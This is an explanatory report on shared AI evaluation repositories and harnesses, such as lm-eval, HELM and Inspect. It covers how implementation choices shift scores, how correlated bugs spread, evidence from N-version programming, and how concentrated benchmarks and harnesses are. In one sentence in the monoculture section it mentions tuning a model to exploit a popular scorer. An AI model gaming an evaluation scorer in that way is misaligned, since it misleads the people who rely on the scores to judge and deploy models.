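# Monoculture and single points of failure in shared AI evaluation repositories

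## What is a shared evaluation repository, and why do researchers use one?

A shared evaluation repository is a collection of tests for AI models, written as code, that many research groups install and run. People use the scores to compare models, decide whether a model is fit to deploy, and judge whether it needs specific rules, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024).

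A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation harness is the software that runs a model on a benchmark, scores the outputs and reports the results. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, describes the benchmark as the "what" of evaluation and the harness as the "how". An evaluation repository holds an implementation of each benchmark, which is the code that lets a harness run it. Often the benchmark's creators have already released their own code, the reference implementation, and the repository's version may follow it closely or loosely.

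One benchmark can have several implementations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* index, a catalogue of tests that run on the institute's software, lists DS-1000 twice. Both entries cover the same thousand data-science programming problems, but in one the model writes out its code directly, while in the other it works as an agent, using tools over many turns.

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models or agents by benchmark score. Its publisher may not have run the tests. *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (Von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues, 2022) describes leaderboards at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. These leaderboards mix verified scores with self-reported ones. A register is only an index of evaluations whose code is stored in other repositories.

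"Harness" has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) uses the word for the program around a model, which builds the model's context, calls its tools and determines when to stop. That program is also called a scaffold, which distinguishes it from the testing software.

### One question, from file to score

The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* framework uses an item from HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense about physical situations, as a worked example. The item describes pet groomers demonstrating how to groom a pet, then gives four possible continuations. In the sensible one, the groomer shows how to trim a dog's hair with electric shears, while in another the person "installs and interacts with a sleeping pet".

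The harness first loads the data. HellaSwag stores the right answer as a number, which the code converts to a letter from A to D. Whoever writes the code also has to decide the order of the options. Inspect's example shuffles them with a fixed random seed and updates the correct letter to match. Code that keeps the published order can produce a different score for any model that tends to pick a particular letter.

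The harness then inserts each question into a prompt template, which is a fixed text. Two styles are common. In the cloze style, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer. In the style of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the prompt lists lettered options and the model answers with a letter. Biderman and colleagues tested five models both ways on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% in the cloze style to 72.4% with letters, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, which is close to guessing. Mistral-7B's lead over GPT-NeoX-20B is therefore 12 points with the cloze template and 46 with the lettered one.

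When the harness then calls the model for a written reply, it caps the reply's length, and a capable model fails if the cap cuts off its reply before the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied only this cap while running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems with free-form answers. Accuracy was 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. Nobody would choose a cap of eight for maths problems, but a busy researcher might leave it at 256, which gave 51.55%, or 512, which gave 92.04%.

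The reply is free text, and the harness has to extract an answer from it. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same saved set of GSM8K replies. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.37%, taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser pattern built on stock phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. The first two scores differ by only 2.5 points, so the choice of rule doesn't always change the score much, but a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which kind of rule produced it. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. In an example from *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), one rule picked up an answer from the middle of the model's reasoning and missed the explicit final answer.

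Scoring is simple when the harness has a letter in hand, since it only has to compare that letter with the key. In the cloze style there is no reply to read, and the scorer works from probabilities instead. For a question *x* and a candidate answer *a* made of *m* tokens, it computes

log P(*a* | *x*) = Σ log p(*aᵢ* | *x*, *a₁*, …, *aᵢ₋₁*), summed over *i* = 1 to *m*,

and takes the candidate with the highest total. Each extra token adds a negative number (or at best zero), so the raw total tends to favour short answers. Suppose the sleeping-pet ending has 10 tokens with an average log probability of −2.0, and the correct ending has 18 tokens with an average of −1.5. The totals are −20 and −27, and the sleeping pet wins. Divide each total by its number of tokens and the correct ending wins. Biderman and colleagues list this correction along with two others, one that divides by length in bytes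 and one that subtracts how probable the answer would be with no question at all. All of them are defensible.

Different harnesses can also score the same behaviour differently. *Rollout Cards* (2026) gives the example of a reply that hedges between options on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two harnesses would give it no credit. A third, which uses the probability the model assigns to the right option instead of the text of the reply, would probably count it as correct.

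Last, the harness averages the results. MMLU's official script averages over all questions (the micro average), but some people average the 57 subject scores instead (the macro average). Biderman and colleagues report that this choice moves results by several points. For example, if a model gets 90% of 100 questions right in one subject and 50% of 1,500 in another, its macro average is 70% and its micro average is 52.5%.

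None of these choices necessarily produces an error message. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software testing, where a test passes or fails. A benchmark score is an average on a continuous scale, so a fault in the evaluation can look like a small change in the model's ability.

### The main shared systems

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, develops the LM Evaluation Harness, usually shortened to lm-eval. It is both a harness and a repository, since the software comes with a library of benchmark implementations, most of them short configuration files that users can edit. Its developers decline to say which benchmarks matter, but they do have opinions about how to run each one, and they ship every implementation with a default setup.

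*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, puts benchmarks into a standard format, reaches models from many companies through one interface, and measures things besides accuracy, such as bias, toxicity and efficiency. Stanford also publishes leaderboards from the results. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since 1 June 2026, and they add no new evaluations to the leaderboards.

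Inspect, which people confuse with Inspect Evals, is a framework made up of a harness and the parts for building new evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset, a "solver" that produces an answer (anything from a single model call to a full agent) and a scorer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI, released Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, which IT Brief New Zealand describes as a nonprofit focused on AI evaluation. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is a founder of Meridian Labs, according to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

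Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made evaluations that run on Inspect. AISI started it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, it holds more than 120 evaluations, which make up more than 200 tasks. Since May 2026 it has accepted new evaluations only as register entries. A different team from Inspect's has run it for most of its life. Jay, its head of technology and standards, called the structure "pretty confusing" when explaining that Arcadia Impact maintained the collection under contract to AISI. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, has since become the maintainer, according to the notes to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) release.

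### The case for sharing

Biderman and colleagues, who build lm-eval, compare the way a benchmark spreads to a game of telephone. Its creators release it with some code. Other groups rewrite that code to fit their own models, a third set of groups copies the rewrite, and details get lost along the way. They also cite researchers who found that even BBQ, a single test of social bias, takes many hours to implement well. A company that announces a new model may report results on dozens of such tests, and a small team cannot check them all. With a common harness, one group implements each test carefully and everyone else installs that code.

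Their other argument is that a shared repository makes scores easier to compare. Model developers often copy rivals' scores from published reports, sometimes because they don't have the access needed to run the rival model. Such a comparison is valid only if both sides ran the same test in the same way. Biderman and colleagues recount a 2023 analysis in which three independent implementations of MMLU produced widely different scores and even ranked the models differently. If researchers report the name of an lm-eval task and the version of the code, others can run exactly the same test.

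*dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on new language models, gives some indication of how large the problem is in ordinary use. It compares 18 scores from a re-implemented harness with those published by the tested models' developers. The median difference was only about two points, but two of the coding comparisons differed by about 13 because the developers' scripts generated or cleaned up the code differently. Even two points can matter, since *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* puts the gains that papers treat as meaningful advances at two to four points.

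A common harness makes scores comparable, but not necessarily correct. When Biderman and colleagues choose a default for lm-eval, they first look for a procedure that model trainers widely agree on, then for a clear official implementation. They do this because trainers are hard to persuade and many don't let outsiders run their models, so others have to copy the trainers' setup to get a fair comparison. This seems sensible, but the default can then differ from what the benchmark's authors wrote, and everyone who accepts it will differ in the same way.

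The argument for Inspect Evals is similar. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire wrote that organisations had kept their implementations to themselves, which led to duplicated work, little peer review and fewer evaluations run. He emphasised agent benchmarks, which had been slow and complicated to set up but could now be started with one command. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) report on eight months of maintaining the collection, which then held just over 70 evaluations. Its intended users were researchers who study evaluation and scaling, analysts who prepare performance data for decision-makers, and technical teams that test their own models against industry benchmarks. In their experience, papers leave out details and reference implementations contain bugs, and no single organisation can deal with these problems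 alone. They add that organisations waste computing power by each reproducing the same results.

All of these people run or build shared systems, and none of them measured the hours saved. There is some evidence from users. AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* argues that the benefits compound as more developers use the same framework. But Arcadia Impact's 2025 *Inspect Evals* funding appeal cites feedback from staff at AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, showing that some users did not trust the implementations and duplicated effort by running their own checks. The saving therefore depends on whether users trust the shared code. So far, the case that shared repositories make scores comparable looks stronger than the case that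 they save labour.

Abbas and colleagues also describe four risks, in three sentences of the impact statement at the end of their paper. Central repositories could become single points of failure, components whose error or loss damages everything that depends on them. They could create evaluation monocultures, in which most groups run the same tests and so overlook the same capabilities. Errors or biases in one implementation could spread to everyone who adopts it, and the push for standards could stifle new evaluation methods. Abbas and colleagues maintain such a repository, so they were well placed to see these risks, but they don't test any of them or estimate how likely or harmful they are.

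## When does sharing one implementation make errors worse, and when does it make them rarer?

One error spreading to every user is an example of a common-cause failure, in which several results go wrong together because they share a faulty component. Shared code makes this kind of failure more likely, but it can also make errors rarer overall. A toy example with invented numbers shows both effects.

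Suppose ten groups want to run the same benchmark. If each writes its own code, each has a 20% chance of a serious bug, independent of the others. If they all install one shared implementation, more people review it, and the chance of a serious bug falls to 5%.

| | Ten separate implementations | One shared implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong results | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one group is wrong | 89% | 5% |
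| Chance that six or more groups are wrong | 0.6% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 |

A group that only cares about its own score should prefer the shared code, which cuts its risk from 20% to 5%. But separate code is better for someone who reads all ten results and trusts the majority. Separate code also makes bugs easier to detect, because some groups will almost certainly have working code and their scores will differ from the wrong ones. With shared code, the ten scores agree whether or not there is a bug.

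How much this matters depends on how bad it is for everyone to be wrong at once. Suppose that one wrong result does one unit of harm and that the harm from scattered errors simply adds up. Separate code then does 2 units of harm on average. Shared code has a 5% chance of making all ten results wrong together, so it does more harm on average only if that outcome does more than 40 units of harm, four times as much as ten scattered errors. This could happen if, for instance, all ten results feed into one decision to deploy a model. If review is poor and the shared code has a 15% chance of a bug, the threshold drops to about 13 units. The case for sharing therefore depends heavily on how much more reliable the shared code is.

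The figure of 1 in 10 million depends on the groups making mistakes independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the benchmark's paper describes the scoring rule misleadingly and that all ten groups make the same mistake as a result. Each group's overall risk can still be 20%, but the chance that all ten are wrong is now at least 2%, about 200,000 times higher. Separate code offers much less protection if the groups work from the same flawed description.

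### Averages and rankings

The same problem affects averages. Let *m* groups each report a score for the same model. Each score has an error with variance *s*², and any two groups' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the summed errors has *m* terms of *s*² and *m*(*m* − 1) terms of *rs*². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the average:

*s*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) / *m*

For ten groups, this variance is 0.1*s*² when *r* = 0, 0.55*s*² when *r* = 0.5, and *s*² when *r* = 1. If a single score is typically off by 3 points, the average of ten is typically off by about 0.9, 2.2 or 3 points respectively, so averaging does not help at all when *r* = 1. When *r* = 0.5, the ten results are about as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more groups barely helps because the variance cannot fall below 0.5*s*².

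Most people who look at benchmark scores want to know which model is better, though, and correlated errors can help with that comparison. If one group tests two models with the same code, and *r* is now the correlation between the errors in the two models' scores, the difference between the scores has variance 2*s*²(1 − *r*). This falls to zero when *r* = 1, because an error that affects both scores equally cancels out.

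Suppose model A really answers 80% of the questions correctly and model B 76%. A faulty answer key that lowers both scores by 5 points still leaves A ahead, at 75 to 71. The fault matters, however, if a company adds safeguards to any model that scores above 78, because A now falls below that threshold. Now suppose the answer key is fine, but the scorer accepts only replies that end in a particular phrase, and A leaves out the phrase in one correct reply out of ten. A drops to 72 while B stays at 76. Every group that uses this scorer will report that B is better, and their agreement will look like replication.

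A shared harness can favour some scaffolds in the same way. If it stops any command after 60 seconds, an agent whose scaffold runs long programs in one go will fail tasks that agents with other scaffolds complete. Biderman and colleagues found a real uneven effect when they compared prompt templates, with lettered options raising one model's score and lowering another's. A shared fault can therefore change rankings even when everyone used the same code.

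### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers faced this question long before AI benchmarks, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority's output. The idea comes from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of multi-version software, points out that it does not immediately follow that design mistakes will also cause failures at different times.

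The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked alone from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

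Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

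The mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lie on a line, handled the case where the angle is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same kinds of mistakes. They didn't think the specification caused the mistakes, because another research institute had used an earlier version and they had rewritten it to remove the ambiguities found there.

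Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the student programmers had followed no rigorous process, that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that the testing was inadequate. They also cited their own six-version experiment, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had used the method Avizienis published, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also argued that the UCLA team's longer specification left less room for diversity because it dictated the algorithms.

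Knight and Leveson's most useful answer is their finding that quite different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input. A vote is affected whenever programs fail together, so counting only identical faults misses some of the problem. The NASA-led study, with 20 programs from four universities, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. On that narrow question, Knight and Leveson seem clearly right.

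Their data show a large benefit from using multiple versions, and they didn't conclude that the approach is useless. The average single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about 1. Voting therefore removed most of the failures but left many more than independence would have. That difference is serious for aircraft, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such systems need. Benchmark scores don't need to be nearly that reliable.

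AI has made the experiment easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same missile specification to coding agents built on 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screen, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. Versions among the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of them, across languages and vendors, made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

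Voting among groups of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 per single version to 131. But one bad version accounts for more than half of the individual failures, and without it single versions would average about 173. Voting is much better at removing the failures of one terrible program than at removing a mistake that many programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar on 224 programming problems with twelve models, most of them small and now old. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved 43% and 44%, respectively, of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, this fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for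 unconventional solutions. A team that wants a second implementation as a check should therefore at least have a different model write it.

This evidence partly applies to evaluation because groups that implement the same benchmark separately start from the same paper and face the same difficult parts. Their bugs are therefore probably correlated, which would make the left-hand column of the table above too optimistic. Unlike Knight and Leveson's carefully checked specification, benchmark papers often leave out details. When a detail is missing, the groups could all make the same wrong guess or make different guesses, and only different guesses would show up as disagreement.

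Knight and Leveson had a trusted reference program, while research groups whose benchmark scores differ often can't tell which is right. A voting system also compares its versions on every input, whereas research groups compare only final scores, if they compare anything. Two implementations can reach the same average while disagreeing on many questions. Knight and Leveson warned against treating agreement between two versions as proof that both are correct. Checking a new implementation of a benchmark against the published score has the same weakness.

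### The monoculture argument

People who worry about shared systems often compare them to a monoculture, a farm that grows a single crop and can lose everything to one disease. The comparison reached AI research by way of computer security and hiring. (Epistemic monoculture is a separate idea, about researchers who all come to ask the same questions.)

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the monoculture argument to Microsoft, whose Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerability. The paper argued that redundancy, such as a backup generator, protects against random faults but does little against a failure that cascades from machine to machine, because the backup has the same flaw. For cascading failures, it recommended using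 different kinds of system. It proposed that no operating system should make up more than half of the installed base in a government or a critical industry.

The distinction between redundancy and diversity applies directly here. Running a shared harness on ten more machines averages out randomness in the model's replies but repeats any bug in the scorer ten times. The idea of a cap applies less well, because Geer and colleagues were worried about attackers, who look for the flaw that reaches the most machines, while ordinary benchmark bugs are accidental. The security argument has more force when someone tunes a model to exploit a popular scorer, since that person is closer to an attacker. Windows was also closed and hard to leave, whereas the main evaluation repositories are open source, so a suspicious user can read the code, fix it, or copy it and go elsewhere.

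Microsoft's later response suggests a compromise. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), the company decided to add code-scrambling to Windows Vista so that copies of the same system would differ enough to resist worms and viruses. A shared harness could also include some variety, for example by running several answer-extraction rules and flagging questions where the rules give different answers.

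*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argues that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions even if it never breaks down and is more accurate than the alternatives. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes.

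If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human and both firms use it, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. It would do better with its own evaluator, who offers a fresh opinion on who is best. At some higher level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well, on average, with either method. But a firm that uses its own evaluator does better if its rival also uses a human, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. So at this level of accuracy, two firms with human evaluators do better than two firms that share the algorithm. If the algorithm is then made very slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this for any level of human accuracy, under two conditions on how rankings go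 wrong.

The incentives look similar in the toy example, where each group has good reason to install the shared code and little reason to consider the lost cross-check. But the theorem's mechanism depends on firms competing for candidates, because when one firm hires someone, the other can't. By contrast, ten companies can all adopt the same model if a shared benchmark correctly identifies it as the best. So the theorem is no reason to think that a more accurate shared benchmark would lead to worse choices.

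Even in hiring, the problem may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. Raghavan returns to the question with the philosopher Brian Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They call it implausible that separate decision-makers make independent errors, as the earlier model assumed. They add that a single system may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes trace back to one algorithm. Similarly, a single fix to a bug in a shared scorer corrects future results for everyone who updates.

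Their most relevant result for evaluation concerns a third option, a shared system that combines several different ones. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates of varying quality. The firms either shared a single noisy estimate of each candidate, made their own separate estimates, or shared the average of those separate estimates. The shared average did best, closely followed by separate estimates, with the single shared estimate further behind. By analogy, a repository could hold several independently written scorers and report their combined result. The gain would depend on how independent the scorers' errors were, and the experiments with coding agents suggest it would probably be smaller than in the simulation. Somebody would also have to write and maintain all the scorers.

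Research groups rarely share everything, and in *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to systems that share only some of their parts. They list evaluations, datasets and models among the things that machine learning researchers share. They hypothesize that decision-makers who share components will fail the same individuals more often. To test this, they divide the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance, and higher values mean that the systems all fail the same people more often than chance would predict.

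For two groups in the toy example, the measure is 1 with separate code and 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05) = 20 with shared code. Yet each group is only a quarter as likely to be wrong with shared code, and the chance that both are wrong rises only slightly, from 4% to 5%. The measure reflects how concentrated the failures are, so a reader also needs the failure rate to know whether sharing did harm.

Bommasani and colleagues used credit and census data to train models for different prediction tasks, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same population. Sharing the records generally made the models fail the same people more often, with some exceptions. In the credit data, the error rates were nearly identical either way, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Similarly, a shared scorer can have a low average error and still make serious errors on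 one unusual model, and every group that uses the scorer to test that model will repeat them.

Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, the systems that shared no pretrained model had the most concentrated failures, contrary to what Bommasani and colleagues expected. They suspect that the shared model's much broader training kept the systems from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. By analogy, a harness tried on many models might avoid mistakes that hurried groups would each make alone, but the experiments varied training data and pretrained models, not the code that scored the answers.

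## How concentrated is AI evaluation?

A fault spreads further when more groups rely on the faulty part. Groups that evaluate AI can share at least four kinds of parts: benchmarks, harness code, judge models (language models that score other models' outputs) and the services that host the data. A field can share one of these heavily and another hardly at all. If ten companies each write their own benchmark but run them all on one harness, an error in one benchmark's answer key affects one company's results, while a bug in the harness's answer extraction could affect the results of all ten.

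### Who makes the benchmarks

Most of the research is about benchmarks. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied papers from 2015 to 2020 in Papers With Code, a community catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they used. For each task, such as face recognition, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when papers use every dataset equally often and 1 when they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60. With their correction for small samples, a task with five datasets has that value if the datasets account for 55%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5% of uses.

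After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period, though the trend was weaker in language tasks. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Koch and colleagues don't think this is all bad, because researchers need to work on the same benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and some data is too expensive or too private for most groups to collect.

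Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, have more recent figures. They compared 418 models from a Stanford catalogue with benchmarks from a public list kept by the company Evidently AI. Of the 248 benchmarks on the list, 134 had a public paper, code and data under an open licence. They gave each benchmark an authority score based on its citations, *c*, and its stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, *s*, which developers use to bookmark projects:

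authority = log(1 + *c*) + 0.25 log(1 + *s*)

They then split each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions and added up each institution's shares. The logarithms shrink large differences, so a benchmark with 5,000 citations and 1,000 stars gets only about twice the score of one with 50 citations and 100 stars. An institution therefore gains more from helping create many benchmarks than from creating one very famous one.

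The top institution held about 31% of all authority, and the next two held 9.4% and 8.3%, so three of the 424 institutions held nearly half. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the benchmarks. Model development was less concentrated, and the most prolific developer made about 17% of the models.

Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. Cebrian and colleagues give a Gini coefficient of about 0.89 for authority among institutions, but a chart of benchmarks by country shows almost the same figure, 0.889, and the robustness table for the authority results starts from 0.675. They also report a Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares, of 0.042 for institutions. A single institution with a 31% share would contribute 0.096, so the 31% share and the reported index can't describe the same distribution. The affiliations are also uncertain,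 because a language model supplied them from each paper's title and year and the author's name. A few institutions probably do dominate, but the exact degree is unclear.

It is also unclear whether concentration is rising. The paper's best estimate is that benchmark concentration fell by about 14% a year, but the confidence interval includes no change.

Authority also differs from use, as only three of the 20 highest-scoring benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K and MATH) are among HELM's core tests. And if one institution contributes to 30 benchmarks, a bug in one usually won't affect the others unless they share code. Concentration among institutions is more of a worry for the choice of what to measure, because the same few groups decide which abilities to test.

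### Would more new benchmarks help?

Cebrian and colleagues built a simulation to explore what drives concentration. At each of 10,000 steps, one evaluator arrives. With probability *γ* she publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise she picks an existing one, and her chance of picking benchmark *i* is

*Pᵢ* = *Aᵢ*^1.5 · exp(−*βOᵢ*) / Σ *Aⱼ*^1.5 · exp(−*βOⱼ*), summed over all benchmarks *j*.

Here *A* is a benchmark's authority and *O* is its "over-fit debt", or how stale it has become through reuse. When an evaluator picks a benchmark, both values rise by one for that benchmark, and *O* falls slightly for all the others. The number *β* sets how strongly evaluators avoid stale benchmarks.

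Suppose two benchmarks have authorities of 40 and 10 and no debts. The first has 80% of the authority, but the exponent of 1.5 gives it an 89% chance of being picked next, so it tends to pull further ahead. If it has a debt of 20 and *β* is 0.05, the highest value in the simulation, its chance falls to 75%.

When almost no new benchmarks appeared, one benchmark ended up with nearly all the authority, no matter how strong the penalty for staleness was. Once the rate of new benchmarks (*γ*) reached about 1 in 10,000, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, fell below 0.2 and stayed low at almost any penalty. Cebrian and colleagues conclude that the rate of new benchmarks matters much more than penalties for overused ones.

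This result is hard to reconcile with the published rules. A rate of 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 steps produces one new benchmark on average. Adding one benchmark to a monopoly could lower the HHI to 0.5 at best, and an HHI below 0.2 needs at least six benchmarks. The new benchmark would also attract few evaluators. If it starts with an authority of 1 and the existing benchmark has 1,000, and neither has any debt, about one evaluator in 31,600 will choose it. The paper doesn't state how many benchmarks the simulation starts with or how much authority a new one gets, and the result must depend heavily on such details.

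Even with those details settled, a model this simple could show only that new benchmarks would reduce concentration if evaluators behaved as it assumes. Its benchmarks don't differ in quality, and its evaluators never need to compare their results with older ones, although that need is one of the main reasons researchers stick with a familiar test. Cebrian and colleagues also chose the exponent instead of fitting it to data.

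The real-world evidence is less encouraging than the simulation. Koch and colleagues found that most research communities had created more datasets than they borrowed from other fields, but used the borrowed ones more. They warn that simply asking for more datasets may not diversify what people use. In Cebrian and colleagues' data, the number of benchmarks grew quickly after 2021, but concentration did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

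### What AI companies advertise

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found what looks like the opposite of a monoculture. They recorded every benchmark that 11 major AI developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one model release. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to advertise their own models.

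A few tests recur often in the same data. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American maths competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and 74.5% featured at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A count of benchmark names gives AIME 2025 the same weight as a test that one company mentioned once, so the list is fragmented even though any given announcement will probably include a familiar test.

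The Gini coefficient can mislead in a similar way. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers 152 papers on models that analyse satellite images and similar data. The papers used 401 benchmarks with a Gini coefficient of 0.51, not far below the median that Koch and colleagues found. Yet the three most popular benchmarks made up only 10.6% of the evaluations, and about a third of the papers used none of the top ten. Hundreds of rarely used benchmarks can make the coefficient fairly high even if there is no test that everyone uses. The share of results that depends on the most popular test is a more useful guide to the risk of a single point of failure.

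Influence can also be concentrated while announcements are scattered for other reasons. Citations build up over years, and an old benchmark can stay influential after companies stop advertising it. By contrast, 71.9% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were at most about three years old. Companies also choose what to advertise. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer documents in which developers usually report safety tests, so their figures don't cover everything the developers ran.

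Two companies can advertise different benchmarks and run them with the same code, so variety among benchmarks does little to expose a bug in that code. Exposing the bug takes separate code for the same benchmark, which seems to be rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

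### Who uses which harness

Nobody seems to have counted how many evaluations run on each harness. The closest thing to a survey is the shared database of results described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026). It covers 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats, which suggests a lot of variety, but the team first wrote automatic importers for HELM, lm-eval and Inspect, three widely used harnesses.

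Organisations that test advanced models for dangerous abilities are moving most clearly towards one system, Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute runs many of its own tests on Inspect and reports that other government institutions have adopted it. Its American counterpart, CAISI (2025), says it uses Inspect to run evaluations. Apollo Research has also adopted Inspect and hopes that others will converge on it, partly because rewriting tests for its partners' frameworks had been painful. Before switching, Apollo considered the loss of control, slower delivery of new features and the work of moving its old tests. It didn't list the loss of an independent check among the drawbacks, much as the toy example with ten groups would predict.

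METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, also switched to Inspect from Vivaria, the system it had built in 2023. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks with both systems. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. Most of these differences could be noise, but o3 and GPT-4o had significantly higher task scores with Vivaria. METR suspects that the scaffold, including its prompts, caused this, because it differed between the two systems. On a newer set of tasks, METR compared three models and found that each had nearly the same time horizon with both systems.

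The overall effect was small, which is reassuring about both systems. But METR could only check this because it had two of them. METR's *Vivaria* page now recommends Inspect for new projects and says Vivaria's development has slowed, so a future fault in Inspect will be harder to spot by comparing the two.

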